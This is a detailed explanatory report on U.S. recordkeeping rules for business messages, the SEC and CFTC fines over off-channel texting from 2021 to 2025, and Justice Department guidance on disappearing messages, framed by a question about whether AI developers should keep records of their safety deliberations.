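# Fines for Off-Channel and Disappearing Business Messages, and Whether AI Developers Should Have to Keep Their Safety Deliberations

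## Who has to keep business messages, and why: the rules before 2021

Off-channel communications are business messages that people send on an app or device their employer does not archive, such as a banker's text to a client from a personal phone. In the United States, firms that trade securities or manage other people's money must keep many of their business messages for years, so a firm can break the law by failing to keep even a harmless message. Between December 2021 and January 2025, two federal agencies fined more than 100 financial firms for such failures. Over the same years, the Justice Department began to consider how companies handled personal devices and disappearing messages when it judged any company's compliance program. A newer question is whether the companies that train the most capable AI models should have to keep the messages in which their staff decide whether a model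 is safe. Anyone who wants to adapt the financial rules for this purpose needs to know that they require less than people tend to assume in some areas and much more in others.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the markets in stocks and bonds and oversees broker-dealers and investment advisers. Broker-dealers are firms registered to trade securities for customers or for themselves, and investment advisers are firms registered to give investment advice or manage money for a fee. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has a similar job for futures and most swaps, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or an interest rate. Both agencies can collect fines but cannot send anyone to prison. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the brokers' private self-regulator. It writes rules, inspects firms and fines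 them. Broker-dealers have to belong to it, as the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes by companies of every kind.

### Messages in the wrong place and messages that delete themselves

People often confuse off-channel messaging with ephemeral messaging. An off-channel message is sent outside the systems the firm uses to keep records. For example, a trader texts a client from a personal phone, and the text stays on that phone for years, but the firm has no copy. With ephemeral messaging, the app deletes messages after a set time, as Signal does once a user turns on its timer.

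A message can be off-channel or ephemeral without being both. An ordinary text on a personal phone is off-channel, but it may still exist after the phone is gone. A firm can let staff use an app with ephemeral messages, which vanish from the screen, and still have its record if an archiving service captures each message as it goes out. A Signal chat on a personal phone with the disappearing-message timer on is both off-channel and ephemeral.

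A brokerage firm must itself keep its business messages and produce them, so it matters where they are stored, and it is no defense that an employee still has them. The Fifth Circuit described off-channel communications as business-related messages on personal devices. That fits most of the cases, but a personal phone with archiving software can comply with the rules, while an unarchived chat program on an office computer does not. Outside finance, few people in government care where a company stores its messages. Such a company can get into trouble for deleting them, but only after a certain point.

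### What the rules require

Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as it now stands in the U.S. Code, requires registered broker-dealers, among others, to "make and keep for prescribed periods such records" as the SEC prescribes by rule. The SEC put the duty to make records in Rule 17a-3 and the duty to keep them in Rule 17a-4. It adopted both rules in 1940 to standardize practice across the industry, according to its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement* (2025).

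Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must create. Its text, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a daily blotter of every purchase and sale, ledgers for the firm and for each customer's account, and a memorandum of every order. The memorandum must show the order's terms, the account, when the firm received the order and sent it on, the price and the person responsible. The firm must write one even if the order never goes through. A broker can therefore break the rule without deleting anything, by taking an order over the telephone and not writing it down.

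Rule 17a-4(b)(4) applies to messages that already exist. The eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires a broker-dealer to preserve the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all it sends, including internal ones, that relate to "its business as such". It must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Blotters and ledgers must be kept for six years. The rule doesn't define "business as such", except to specify that it includes security-based swaps, a class of derivatives. Whether the rule is too vague to enforce became a question for the courts in 2026.

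That paragraph does not require anyone to write a message. If two brokers settle something in a corridor, they have nothing to keep. The same is true of most telephone calls, since the only recordings the paragraph mentions are those that the law separately requires for security-based swaps. The obvious weakness of a duty to keep records is that people can talk instead. A duty to make a record does not have that weakness, but someone must specify in advance exactly what the record must contain, which is easier for a stock order than for a discussion.

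The rule also governs how a firm stores its records, and a text on an employee's phone meets none of the storage requirements. An electronic archive must either hold records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase or, under an option the SEC added in 2022, keep a time-stamped log of every change and deletion. The archive needs a backup, and the firm must be ready to give examiners any record immediately.

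Investment advisers come under a different statute, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and a differently worded rule. Rule 204-2(a)(7), in the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, has no general phrase like "business as such". It covers written communications on four subjects:

- recommendations and advice, whether given or only proposed;
- the receipt, payment or delivery of funds or securities;
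- the placing or execution of orders;
- investment performance, including results from a predecessor firm.

SIFMA's *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023), a letter from the main trade association for brokers and asset managers, dates the provision to 1961 and calls its categories narrow. They are narrower than the broker's rule and exclude, for example, an adviser's message about an office lease. But "advice proposed to be given" probably covers much of what an adviser writes. An adviser also has to keep its messages longer than a broker does, for five years from the end of the fiscal year, with the first two years kept in its own office.

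Rule 204-2 also imposes a few unusual duties to write down reasons. When an adviser allows certain staff to buy into a new stock offering or a private placement, it must record the decision and the reasons for it. If it circulates a recommendation of a particular security to ten or more people without giving reasons, it must keep a memorandum of the reasons on file. The rule requires less for proxy votes. The adviser must keep any document it created that was material to the decision, but it doesn't have to create one.

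The CFTC goes further than the SEC. Its Regulation 1.35 requires futures brokers to keep all oral and written communications about quotes, bids, instructions and prices that lead to a trade, including those by telephone, in chat rooms and on mobile devices (Federal Register, 2015). The CFTC named those media in a December 2012 rule, nine years before the SEC's case against JPMorgan began the series of fines over texting.

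The duty is lighter for firms further from the customer. Registered traders and fund operators that belong to an exchange must keep written messages about trades, but Regulation 1.35 does not require them to record calls. Exchange members with no CFTC registration, many of them commercial companies hedging their own costs, do not have to keep text messages. That exemption followed complaints from industry. According to a CFTC staff letter, one group had argued that texts and instant messages had simply replaced telephone calls.

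Swap dealers, the firms that make markets in swaps, have the most detailed duty. The eCFR's *Daily trading records* requires them to log every quote to the nearest minute and keep the calls and messages that led to each swap. Under the eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, they must keep recordings of calls for one year, written messages for five years, and records of the swap itself for the life of the contract plus five years. When the CFTC rewrote its retention rule in the Federal Register (2017), it limited the period for messages sent before a swap trade to five years from the day of the message, so a message about a thirty-year swap does not have to be kept for thirty-five years.

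### Why the law asks this of licensed firms

Customers mostly cannot see what a broker does with their money, and an examiner who arrives two years later can see it only if the firm has kept the evidence. Suppose a customer complains that her broker bought shares at noon for more than they cost that morning. The blotter shows a purchase at 12:04, and the order memorandum shows that the firm received the order at 9:40. Neither record explains the delay. The messages might show that the customer asked the broker to wait, or that the broker was busy buying the same shares for someone else.

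Congress wrote this purpose into the law on swaps. The statute, as quoted in the CFTC's proposed rules, requires dealers to maintain a "complete audit trail for conducting comprehensive and accurate trade reconstructions". It lists e-mail, instant messages and recordings of telephone calls among the records. When the agency amended Regulation 1.35 in 2015, it gave a second purpose, to detect and deter fraud and manipulation. A message helps reconstruct a trade only if somebody later reads it, but it may deter misconduct even if nobody does, because the sender knows that somebody could.

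Regulators can inspect the records that firms have to keep. Under section 17(b) of the Exchange Act, the SEC may conduct reasonable examinations of a broker's records "at any time", even without suspecting wrongdoing. Records kept under CFTC rules are also open to the Justice Department. Firms accept these terms when they register, as a condition of their license to handle other people's money.

The SEC has sometimes understated the burden of keeping records. Its *Rule 17a-4 Supporting Statement* (2016) says that brokers' records are mostly standard and that any prudent person in the securities business would keep them anyway. That seems fair for ledgers and trade confirmations, but a prudent broker seems less likely to store every business text for three years without a rule requiring it.

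### From paper to e-mail to texts

In 1940 the communications a firm could file were on paper. The SEC applied its record-keeping rules to e-mail in February 1997, in the same release that first set general conditions for storing brokers' records electronically. The SEC said that the duty to keep a message depended on its content, not its medium, so firms had to keep an e-mail, internal or external, if it related to their business as such and could discard it if it did not.

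Several large firms did not act on this. In December 2002 the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (FINRA's predecessor) fined five of them $1.65 million each, $8.25 million in all: Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray. Regulators found the gaps in the firms' records while investigating conflicts of interest among stock analysts. Some firms had recorded over their backup tapes, often within a year. Some had left employees to save e-mail on their own hard drives, without a system for checking that they did. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

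Regulators then issued guidance on newer tools. In 2003 the brokers' self-regulator told its members to supervise and retain instant messages as they did e-mail. In April 2017 FINRA said that a firm must make sure it can retain texts and chats before it lets staff use them for business. In December 2018 the SEC's examination staff listed good practices for advisers, including a ban on business use of apps that destroy messages automatically.

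The e-mail fines of 2002 show that the rules were applied to electronic messages long before 2021. The change in 2021 was in the scale of enforcement over texts. Choe and Patrone, lawyers at the firm Milbank, gave a different account in 2026. They wrote that for many years the rules reached only the more formal communications that people put on paper, and that the SEC began applying them to all manner of electronic messages in 2021.

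SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) makes a better case for the industry when it argues that the drafters of the SEC's rules deliberately left out oral communications, and that many electronic messages now serve the same purpose as a brief phone call. That is plainly true of many texts. As conversation moved into text messages, the SEC's record-keeping requirement grew to cover them, though the words of Rule 17a-4(b)(4) did not change. The CFTC responded to the same shift by naming the new media in its rule, so a futures broker reading it in 2013 would have seen them listed.

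### Companies without a license

Most companies have no equivalent of Rule 17a-4(b)(4). *15 USC 78m* requires public companies to keep books and accounts that accurately reflect their transactions, and tax and employment laws require particular records. But no general law requires a carmaker or a software company to keep its employees' messages. Such a company can set its chat system to delete everything after a day. There are respectable reasons to do this, such as leaving less data for a thief to steal and lowering storage bills, but there are also less respectable ones.

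That freedom ends when the company reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation. It must then impose a litigation hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting relevant material. In practice, its lawyers identify the employees likely to have such material, tell them in writing to keep it, have automatic deletion turned off on their accounts and phones, and check that all this was done.

The duty can begin before anyone files a complaint. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case that did much to shape modern practice, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled in 2003 that UBS should have been preserving e-mails by April 2001. Laura Zubulake did not file her first formal complaint until that August, but in April the people around her already expected her to sue.

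Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve spoliation. For electronic evidence in federal civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a judge may do about it. In its current form, in force since December 2015, the rule leads the judge through a series of questions:

1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the messages when it lost them? If it had no reason yet to expect a lawsuit, the inquiry stops here.
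2. Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps? The rule does not demand perfection, and a company that took sensible care may escape.
3. Can the other side get the messages somewhere else, for instance from the recipient's phone? If so, Rule 37(e) provides no remedy.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If it did, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion.
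5. Did the company mean to deprive the other side of the messages? Only then may the judge presume that they were unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the company.

Even gross carelessness is not enough for the penalties in step 5. Since 2002, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, has faced up to twenty years in prison, but that crime also requires intent. By contrast, a broker-dealer can violate Rule 17a-4 without meaning to hide anything, even when no lawsuit is expected and no customer has been harmed.

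### One text, three senders

On March 2, 2020, three people send the same text from their personal phones: "I like the Harlan deal at $42 a share. We should go in this week." A broker sends it to a customer, an investment adviser sends it to a client, and an engineer at a toolmaker sends it to a colleague. The toolmaker is thinking of buying a stake in Harlan, a supplier. None of the three employers archives messages from the app, which deletes them after seven days.

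| Sender | Who must keep the text | Rule | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | The broker-dealer | Exchange Act Rule 17a-4(b)(4): business as such | At least March 2, 2023 |
| Adviser | The advisory firm | Advisers Act Rule 204-2(a)(7)(i): advice given | At least December 31, 2025, if its fiscal year is the calendar year |
| Engineer | Nobody, unless the toolmaker expects a lawsuit or investigation | No general retention rule | No fixed period |

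The broker's firm and the adviser's firm are both in breach, but the toolmaker has done nothing wrong. The two firms would be in breach even if the app had no timer.

If the text instead said "Harlan meeting moved to three," the adviser's firm could discard it, because it concerns none of the four listed subjects. The broker's firm could be less sure, because the message relates to its business in the ordinary sense. SIFMA has asked the SEC to exempt messages like "I am running late" because the current wording gives firms no clear permission to discard them.

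Suppose Harlan's lawyer writes to the toolmaker on March 5, threatening to sue over the negotiations, when the engineer's original text is four days from being deleted. The company now has to find out who was discussing the deal, turn off the timers and save the messages that remain. If it does nothing and the text disappears from both phones on March 9, a judge can begin working through the questions in Rule 37(e). If the letter arrives on March 20 instead, and the toolmaker had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the judge stops at the first question because the company had no duty to keep the text when it was deleted.

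## The SEC and CFTC fines, December 2021 to January 2025

On December 17, 2021, JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC because its staff had done business by text and WhatsApp for years and the bank had kept none of the messages. The five firms that lost their e-mail two decades earlier had paid $1.65 million each. In the three years after JPMorgan's settlement, the two agencies brought the same kind of case against most large Wall Street firms, and then against regional brokers, fund managers and private equity firms. Nearly all settled on terms close to JPMorgan's.

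### How JPMorgan's texts came to light

CFTC staff were investigating some of JPMorgan's trading and had subpoenaed certain communications. A third party then gave them messages showing that JPMorgan traders did business on WhatsApp and by personal text, according to the CFTC (2021). The subpoenas covered some of these messages. When the staff raised the matter, the bank told them it knew of widespread and longstanding use of unapproved apps.

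An examiner reading a firm's archive has little way to tell that texts are missing, though an e-mail conversation that breaks off with "text me" may be a clue. The CFTC found out about unrecorded texting at JPMorgan because somebody outside the bank still had copies of the messages. Investigations into trading at several of the banks it fined in 2022 revealed unrecorded texts there too. Anyone enforcing a duty to keep messages, in finance or elsewhere, needs either similar luck or a way to look at people's phones.

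JPMorgan's policies forbade staff to do business on unapproved apps, but managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the ban, did so themselves. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) reports the bank's admission that the practice was firm-wide and that nobody had hidden it inside the firm. The SEC's findings cover January 2018 to November 2020 and include personal e-mail as well as texts and WhatsApp. The CFTC, whose findings go back to July 2015, put the number of lost messages about the bank's commodities and swaps business in the thousands.

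During those years JPMorgan received subpoenas and voluntary requests from SEC staff in many investigations, and it often did not search its employees' phones before responding. The bank acknowledged that, as a result, SEC staff received some evidence late and sometimes never received it. Neither agency's announcement named the affected investigations or explained what the missing texts might have proved, so an outsider cannot tell whether any wrongdoing went unpunished. Still, JPMorgan's admission is better evidence of harm than exists in most of the later cases.

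The SEC's claims of harm became weaker as the cases went on. In September 2022 it said that the firms' conduct had "likely deprived" it of messages in various investigations. In August 2023 it said this only of "certain of the firms", and in February 2024 of "some". In August and September 2024 it made only the general point that it cannot use records a firm has failed to keep, and in January 2025 it left that sentence out. This may be because the SEC had no open investigation into many of the smaller firms. Still, the argument that texting hinders investigators rests mostly on the cases against JPMorgan and the other big banks.

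The SEC had begun looking at other brokers before it announced the JPMorgan settlement. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *16 “At One Blow”* (2022) dates the start of the enforcement sweep, a group of similar cases against many firms, to September 2021. The SEC made the sweep public with the JPMorgan settlement and gave an e-mail address where other firms could turn themselves in.

### What a settled order contains

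The firm and the agency settled each case in the sweep by agreeing on an order, without a trial. The orders are so similar that it makes sense to examine a standard one part by part.

In the 2022 cases, the firms gathered messages from the personal devices of a sample of their staff, including senior and junior investment bankers and debt and equity traders (SEC, 2022). Such a sample can show that off-channel messaging runs through a firm and reaches its senior people, but not how many messages the firm has lost. In the parallel CFTC cases, the CFTC (2022) could say only that each institution had failed to keep "hundreds if not thousands" of messages.

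The facts come next. The firms admitted them and acknowledged that they had broken the law, which was unusual because the SEC has long allowed most companies to settle without admitting or denying its findings, as the five e-mail firms did in 2002. In their CFTC settlements, however, Bank of America and Nomura neither admitted nor denied certain findings. An admission can be ruinous when customers are waiting to sue over the same facts. It was probably less risky here, because a customer would have had great difficulty showing that an unarchived text had cost her money.

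The order then charges JPMorgan under two paragraphs of Rule 17a-4. The main charge for a broker-dealer is under paragraph (b)(4), which requires it to keep communications relating to its "business as such". The other paragraph requires a broker to produce its records promptly. The rule for investment advisers is narrower and covers four subjects. In the rounds of September 2023 and February 2024, the advisory firms admitted to off-channel messages about one of these subjects, recommendations and advice, given or proposed.

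Almost every firm was also charged with failing to supervise its staff. An employee who does business on a personal phone helps the firm break its record-keeping duty, and the firm commits a second violation if it did not take reasonable steps to prevent or detect this. Most firms had a written policy against such texts, but it did little to help them because the supervisors who should have enforced it were ignoring it too. The SEC charged only firms in these rounds and did not name any of the managers who had been texting.

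The SEC then orders the firm to cease and desist, meaning not to break the same rules again, and censures it, which is a formal reprimand. The firm also pays a penalty. In most of the rounds, firms also gave undertakings, which are promises to take certain steps after the settlement. The main one was to hire an outside compliance consultant to review how the firm retained business messages found on personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke its rules.

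For broker-dealers, the undertakings had a further consequence that the SEC did not mention in its announcements. Section 3(a)(39) of the Exchange Act disqualifies a firm from FINRA membership if the SEC has found that it willfully broke the securities laws or failed to supervise its staff. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, so applying the section literally would have shut down much of Wall Street's brokerage business. In practice, FINRA requires a disqualified firm to apply to stay a member only while the SEC's sanctions are in effect. A censure ends as soon as the SEC issues it, and a fine ends when the firm pays. But an undertaking lasts until the firm completes it, and a consultant's review, with a report and a follow-up a year later, can easily take two years.

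Until the firm has finished, it has to apply to FINRA to remain a member, and FINRA can require a plan of heightened supervision as a condition of approval. Under such a plan, the firm typically makes named managers responsible for particular checks, documents that they have done them and answers to FINRA for the results. Hiring a consultant could therefore burden a broker for much longer than the fine did, even though it looks like the mildest item in the settlement. These membership requirements don't apply to an investment adviser that is not also a broker, because it is not a FINRA member.

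The CFTC issued a separate, similar order to any firm it also licensed. A large bank usually has a broker-dealer regulated by the SEC and a swap dealer regulated by the CFTC, and staff in both text in the same way. Bank of America paid the most in a single round, $125 million to the SEC and $100 million to the CFTC on the same day.

### The rounds and the totals

The agencies fined the biggest banks first, then moved on to smaller firms. The table lists the main rounds of fines and uses the SEC's count of firms. The bracketed numbers in the CFTC column show how many banks or brokers paid, counting affiliates together.

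| Date | Firms (SEC) | SEC penalties | CFTC penalties | Type of firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $75 million (1) | JPMorgan |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.11 billion | $711 million (11) | The largest banks' brokers; Jefferies, Nomura, Cantor Fitzgerald |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | $266 million (5) | Wells Fargo, U.S. arms of foreign banks, smaller investment banks |
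| September 2023 | 10 | $79 million | $20 million (1) | Interactive Brokers, regional brokers, fund managers |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81.25 million | $7 million (2, in March) | Brokers and advisers owned by insurers and regional banks |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | $81 million (3) | Retail brokerage networks, clearing firms, banks |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million | $30 million (1) | Brokers, fund managers, small advisers |
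| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | None | Private equity managers, three broker-dealers |
| **Total** | **104** | **$2.23 billion** | **$1.19 billion** | |

On September 27, 2022, the two agencies together imposed $1.82 billion in fines, about half of the campaign's total. Eight banking groups, among them Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay the SEC $125 million each. In August 2023, the SEC (2023) fined Wells Fargo and the American brokers of several foreign banks, including BNP Paribas and Société Générale. The CFTC (2023) fined four of the banks in that round a total of $260 million and the brokerage Wedbush $6 million, which adds up to the $266 million that a CFTC statement gives for the day.

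After that, the cases moved away from trading floors. In August 2024, four firms with large networks of brokers serving ordinary savers, Ameriprise, Edward Jones, LPL and Raymond James, paid $50 million each, according to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). Apex Clearing paid $6 million in the same round and later challenged its settlement in court. By January 2025, the SEC had also fined Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Carlyle and TPG, which mainly buy whole companies with investors' money.

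The table's $20 million figure for the Interactive Brokers settlement of September 2023 is calculated from the CFTC's running totals, not taken directly from an announcement. The total rose by $33 million, from $1.091 billion on August 8, 2023 to $1.124 billion in March 2024 (CFTC, 2024). Wedbush's $6 million and the $7 million that U.S. Bank and Oppenheimer together paid in March account for $13 million of the increase, which leaves $20 million for Interactive Brokers.

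The SEC counts each legal entity separately in its figure of "more than 100 firms," so Wells Fargo counts as three firms and the asset manager Invesco as two. With affiliates grouped together, the 104 firms in the table come down to 71 businesses.

Published totals for the campaign differ because some cover one agency and some cover both. In November 2024 the SEC (2024) put its own total since December 2021 at more than $2 billion, which excludes everything the CFTC collected. The rounds in the table had reached $2.17 billion by then.

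The SEC also brought smaller cases between the main rounds. HSBC and Scotia Capital paid it a combined $22.5 million in May 2023. The fund manager Senvest paid $6.5 million in April 2024. Three of its senior officers had set their phones to delete messages after thirty days, so their texts were ephemeral as well as off-channel. In September 2024, six credit rating agencies paid a little over $49 million. That month a group of municipal advisers, who help towns and school districts issue bonds, paid between $40,000 and $324,000 each, or about $1.3 million in all (Seward & Kissel, 2024). These cases bring the SEC's total to about $2.31 billion, which is consistent with the agency's later count of 95 actions and $2.3 billion, reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC's new leaders added that the cases had identified no direct harm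 to investors.

In August 2024, the CFTC (2024) counted $1.202 billion in fines from 24 institutions. That total excludes the $3 million that Truist, a large regional bank, paid the same day. It also predates the $30 million from Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, listed in the CFTC's *Enforcement Actions*, and a $2 million settlement with a smaller broker. Including these brings the CFTC total to about $1.24 billion. Adding the SEC's $2.31 billion gives roughly $3.55 billion, close to the "nearly $3.6 billion" tallied by the trade publication Compliance Week.

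### What moved a penalty

Neither agency published a formula, but the amounts suggest that each based its fines mainly on size and set a standard amount for large banks. Ten banking groups (JPMorgan, the eight fined in September 2022, and Wells Fargo) each paid the SEC exactly $125 million. Twelve each paid the CFTC exactly $75 million, from JPMorgan in 2021 to TD Bank in August 2024. Those twelve probably hadn't all lost the same number of messages, and their violations didn't all last the same length of time. The CFTC's findings against JPMorgan and TD Bank both start in 2015, but TD Bank's run nearly three years longer.

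Each agency also seems to have looked mainly at the part of the business it licensed. BNP Paribas and Société Générale, large swap dealers with smaller American brokerages, each paid $75 million to the CFTC but $35 million to the SEC. Oppenheimer, a stockbroker with a minor futures business, paid $12 million to the SEC and $1 million to the CFTC. Focused Wealth Management, a small advisory firm, paid the SEC $325,000, which was at the bottom of the range. The CFTC did not explain in its announcement why Bank of America paid $25 million more than its peers.

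Firms that cooperated after the SEC approached them gained little publicly visible benefit. All 16 firms in the September 2022 round cooperated by collecting messages from their employees' phones, and they paid a combined $1.11 billion. In August 2023 Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, told firms to "self-report, cooperate and remediate", and promised a better outcome to those that did so before the SEC found them.

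Firms that reported themselves again paid less. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) fined Perella Weinberg, an investment bank that had reported itself, $2.5 million, while the other firms paid between $8 million and $35 million. The SEC's *Sixteen Firms to Pay More Than $81 Million Combined to Settle Charges* (2024) lists a $1.25 million fine for Huntington, a regional bank's brokerage group that had also reported itself. Every other firm in that round paid at least $8 million.

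Comparing firms within a round can mislead, because a firm that reported itself may also have been smaller. A better comparison is among investment banks that mainly advise companies on mergers and restructurings. In August 2023 Houlihan Lokey paid the SEC $15 million and Moelis paid $10 million, with no mention of self-reporting. Seven weeks later Perella Weinberg paid its $2.5 million. PJT Partners reported itself and paid $600,000 in January 2025. These banks also differ in size, and fines were generally lower in later rounds, but either effect would have to be large to explain so wide a gap.

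A firm that reported itself paid a smaller penalty, but the other terms stayed much the same. Perella Weinberg still received a censure and a cease-and-desist order and had to hire a consultant, according to NYU SEED's *Perella Weinberg Partners LP*, an entry in New York University's database of SEC cases. As a broker-dealer, it therefore still had the FINRA problem.

Truist forbade business texts on personal phones and made its swap dealer staff declare regularly that they were not sending any. According to the CFTC (2024), the bank then read the agency's published orders against other firms, surveyed its own senior employees and found that the texting was widespread and longstanding, so the declarations had evidently been unreliable. It reported this promptly, and later expanded its sample of messages and shared the results. At that point Truist was the only one of more than 20 CFTC registrants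 in these cases to have reported its own violations.

Truist, which reported itself, paid $5.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the CFTC, or $8.5 million in total. U.S. Bank, another large regional bank, and its brokerage affiliate paid $14 million in early 2024, so coming forward may have saved Truist about 40%. That is a useful discount, though much smaller than the one Perella Weinberg seems to have had. Goldman Sachs, which did not report itself, paid $200 million, but it is a less fair comparison because Goldman is a far bigger trading firm and much of the difference must be due to size.

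Two firms reported themselves and paid no penalty. Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that advises technology companies, investigated itself after seeing the SEC's earlier cases, found that people at various levels had been doing business off-channel, and told the SEC. The SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) says Qatalyst avoided a penalty because it had reported itself, cooperated and already made substantial efforts to comply. It did so even though its senior leadership had continued texting after the JPMorgan case. Atom Investors, an adviser to private funds, also settled without a penalty in September 2024, after reporting itself, cooperating with the SEC and improving its procedures.

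Qatalyst still had to admit breaking the law and accept a censure, and two SEC commissioners objected to the case. Its treatment is also hard to reconcile with that of two other brokers in the same round, Canaccord Genuity and Regions Securities, which had reported themselves too but paid $1.25 million and $750,000 respectively. Qatalyst's earlier compliance efforts presumably explain the difference, but the SEC did not list them in its announcement, so a compliance officer who wanted the same result would have had to guess which ones had counted.

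That uncertainty may help explain why so few firms came forward. The SEC credited only nine of the 71 businesses in the table with reporting themselves. A firm that reported itself could expect a lower penalty, but it was certain to face an investigation, a public admission and legal bills. If it fixed its systems and kept quiet instead, it might never hear from the SEC, particularly if it was small.

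### Milder terms in January 2025

The SEC announced the last round on January 13, 2025, a week before a new president took office and the agency's leadership changed. Nine of the 12 firms were investment advisers, most of them in private equity. Apart from PJT's $600,000, the penalties ran from $4 million to $12 million, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025). Blackstone, one of the largest investment managers in the world, paid the $12 million. Cantor Fitzgerald, a much smaller firm, had paid $10 million in September 2022.

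The SEC's language was also softer. It had called the failures "widespread" and "longstanding" in every earlier round, but *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (SEC, 2025) used neither word. The firms still admitted the facts, accepted a censure and faced the charge of failing to supervise their staff.

In the January 2025 orders, the undertakings changed more than the wording. Earlier rounds had generally required firms to hire an outside consultant, while the January orders relied on the firms' own internal reviews. This saved the private equity managers some money and inconvenience. It mattered more to the three broker-dealers, Charles Schwab, Santander and PJT, because an outside consultant's unfinished work was the main reason a broker stayed under heightened supervision at FINRA.

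The law firm White & Case suggested that the round might be the SEC's last in *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*. The CFTC brought a few more cases under its next acting chairman, Caroline Pham, with much smaller fines. Steptoe's *CFTC Settles First Compliance-Related Charges with Swap Dealers* compares two introducing brokers, firms that take customers' futures orders and pass them to a larger firm. One had paid $2 million under the previous chairman for about five years of violations. The other, part of Bank of New York Mellon, paid about a quarter of that under Pham.

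## Justice Department guidance on disappearing messages, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 the Justice Department has told companies that their handling of messaging apps will affect how severely it treats them if they come under criminal investigation. It can offer leniency, but unlike the SEC and the CFTC, it has no rule requiring companies to keep their messages.

### From a ban to "guidance and controls"

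The department's guidance began with a November 2017 policy on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. Under the policy, a company could expect to avoid prosecution if it reported its own bribery, cooperated fully and fixed what had gone wrong. To earn full credit for this remediation, the company had to prohibit "software that generates but does not appropriately retain business records or communications", as quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn, which gave WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram as examples.

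Allen & Overy's *Instant Messaging Apps and Corporate Record Retention Policies* describes the policy as effectively a ban on apps that delete messages automatically. Read literally, the policy arguably also covered all off-channel messages, since the employer does not retain those either.

This requirement was demanding for a company whose foreign customers did all their business on WhatsApp. The department relaxed the policy on March 8, 2019, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. Willkie (2019) reported that a company now needed only "appropriate guidance and controls" on personal communications and ephemeral messaging that undermined its ability to keep records.

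Alston & Bird's *DOJ's Revised Ephemeral Messaging Policy Amounts to a Distinction* (2019) calls the change largely semantic. That seems about half right. Companies still had to retain their business records, so a company that let its sales staff negotiate contracts over unarchived, disappearing messages would probably have failed to qualify for credit under either version. But under the 2017 wording, a company could lose credit for allowing the app at all, even if staff used it only to arrange taxis. From 2019, it could allow the app, limit what staff discussed there and argue that its controls were good enough.

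On September 15, 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, the Justice Department's second-ranking official, extended the guidance on messaging well beyond bribery cases. She sent her memorandum, *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022), to the criminal, civil, antitrust, environment, tax and national security divisions, the FBI and every U.S. Attorney. Twelve days later, the SEC and CFTC announced their largest round of fines. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Issues New Guidance on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, prosecutors had to consider, at a minimum, whether a company had policies on personal phones and outside messaging apps that let it preserve and collect work messages. More detailed guidance was to follow.

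On March 3, 2023, Kenneth Polite, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, announced a revision of the Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs. This is the list of questions that the division's prosecutors use to judge whether a company makes a serious effort to prevent and detect crime. The division's Fraud Section first published it in February 2017, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster, and the whole division adopted it in April 2019. Companies read it too, because it is their best advance indication of what prosecutors will ask.

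### What prosecutors ask about messages

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) covers messaging in its section on how a company investigates misconduct. This makes sense because a company that cannot read its employees' business messages will have trouble finding out what they did. Prosecutors consider whether a company's messaging policies suit its risks and business needs, and whether they keep business messages "accessible and amenable to preservation by the company" as far as possible. The guidance does not set a retention period or ban any app.

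The guidance groups its questions under three headings. It does not list the documents a company should produce in reply, but some are fairly obvious from the questions.

Under "communication channels", prosecutors ask which channels the company and its employees "use, or allow to be used" for business, and how and why the practice varies between countries and departments. They also ask how the company preserves messages on each channel, which deletion settings each employee can choose, what the company's policy requires, and why it chose that approach. Besides a list of approved apps, a prosecutor would want the settings on the relevant phones at the time of the offense, proof that the archive captured messages, and any memo explaining the company's approach. Because the question covers the apps people actually use, the company needs to have checked which ones those are, as Truist did by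 surveying its senior employees.

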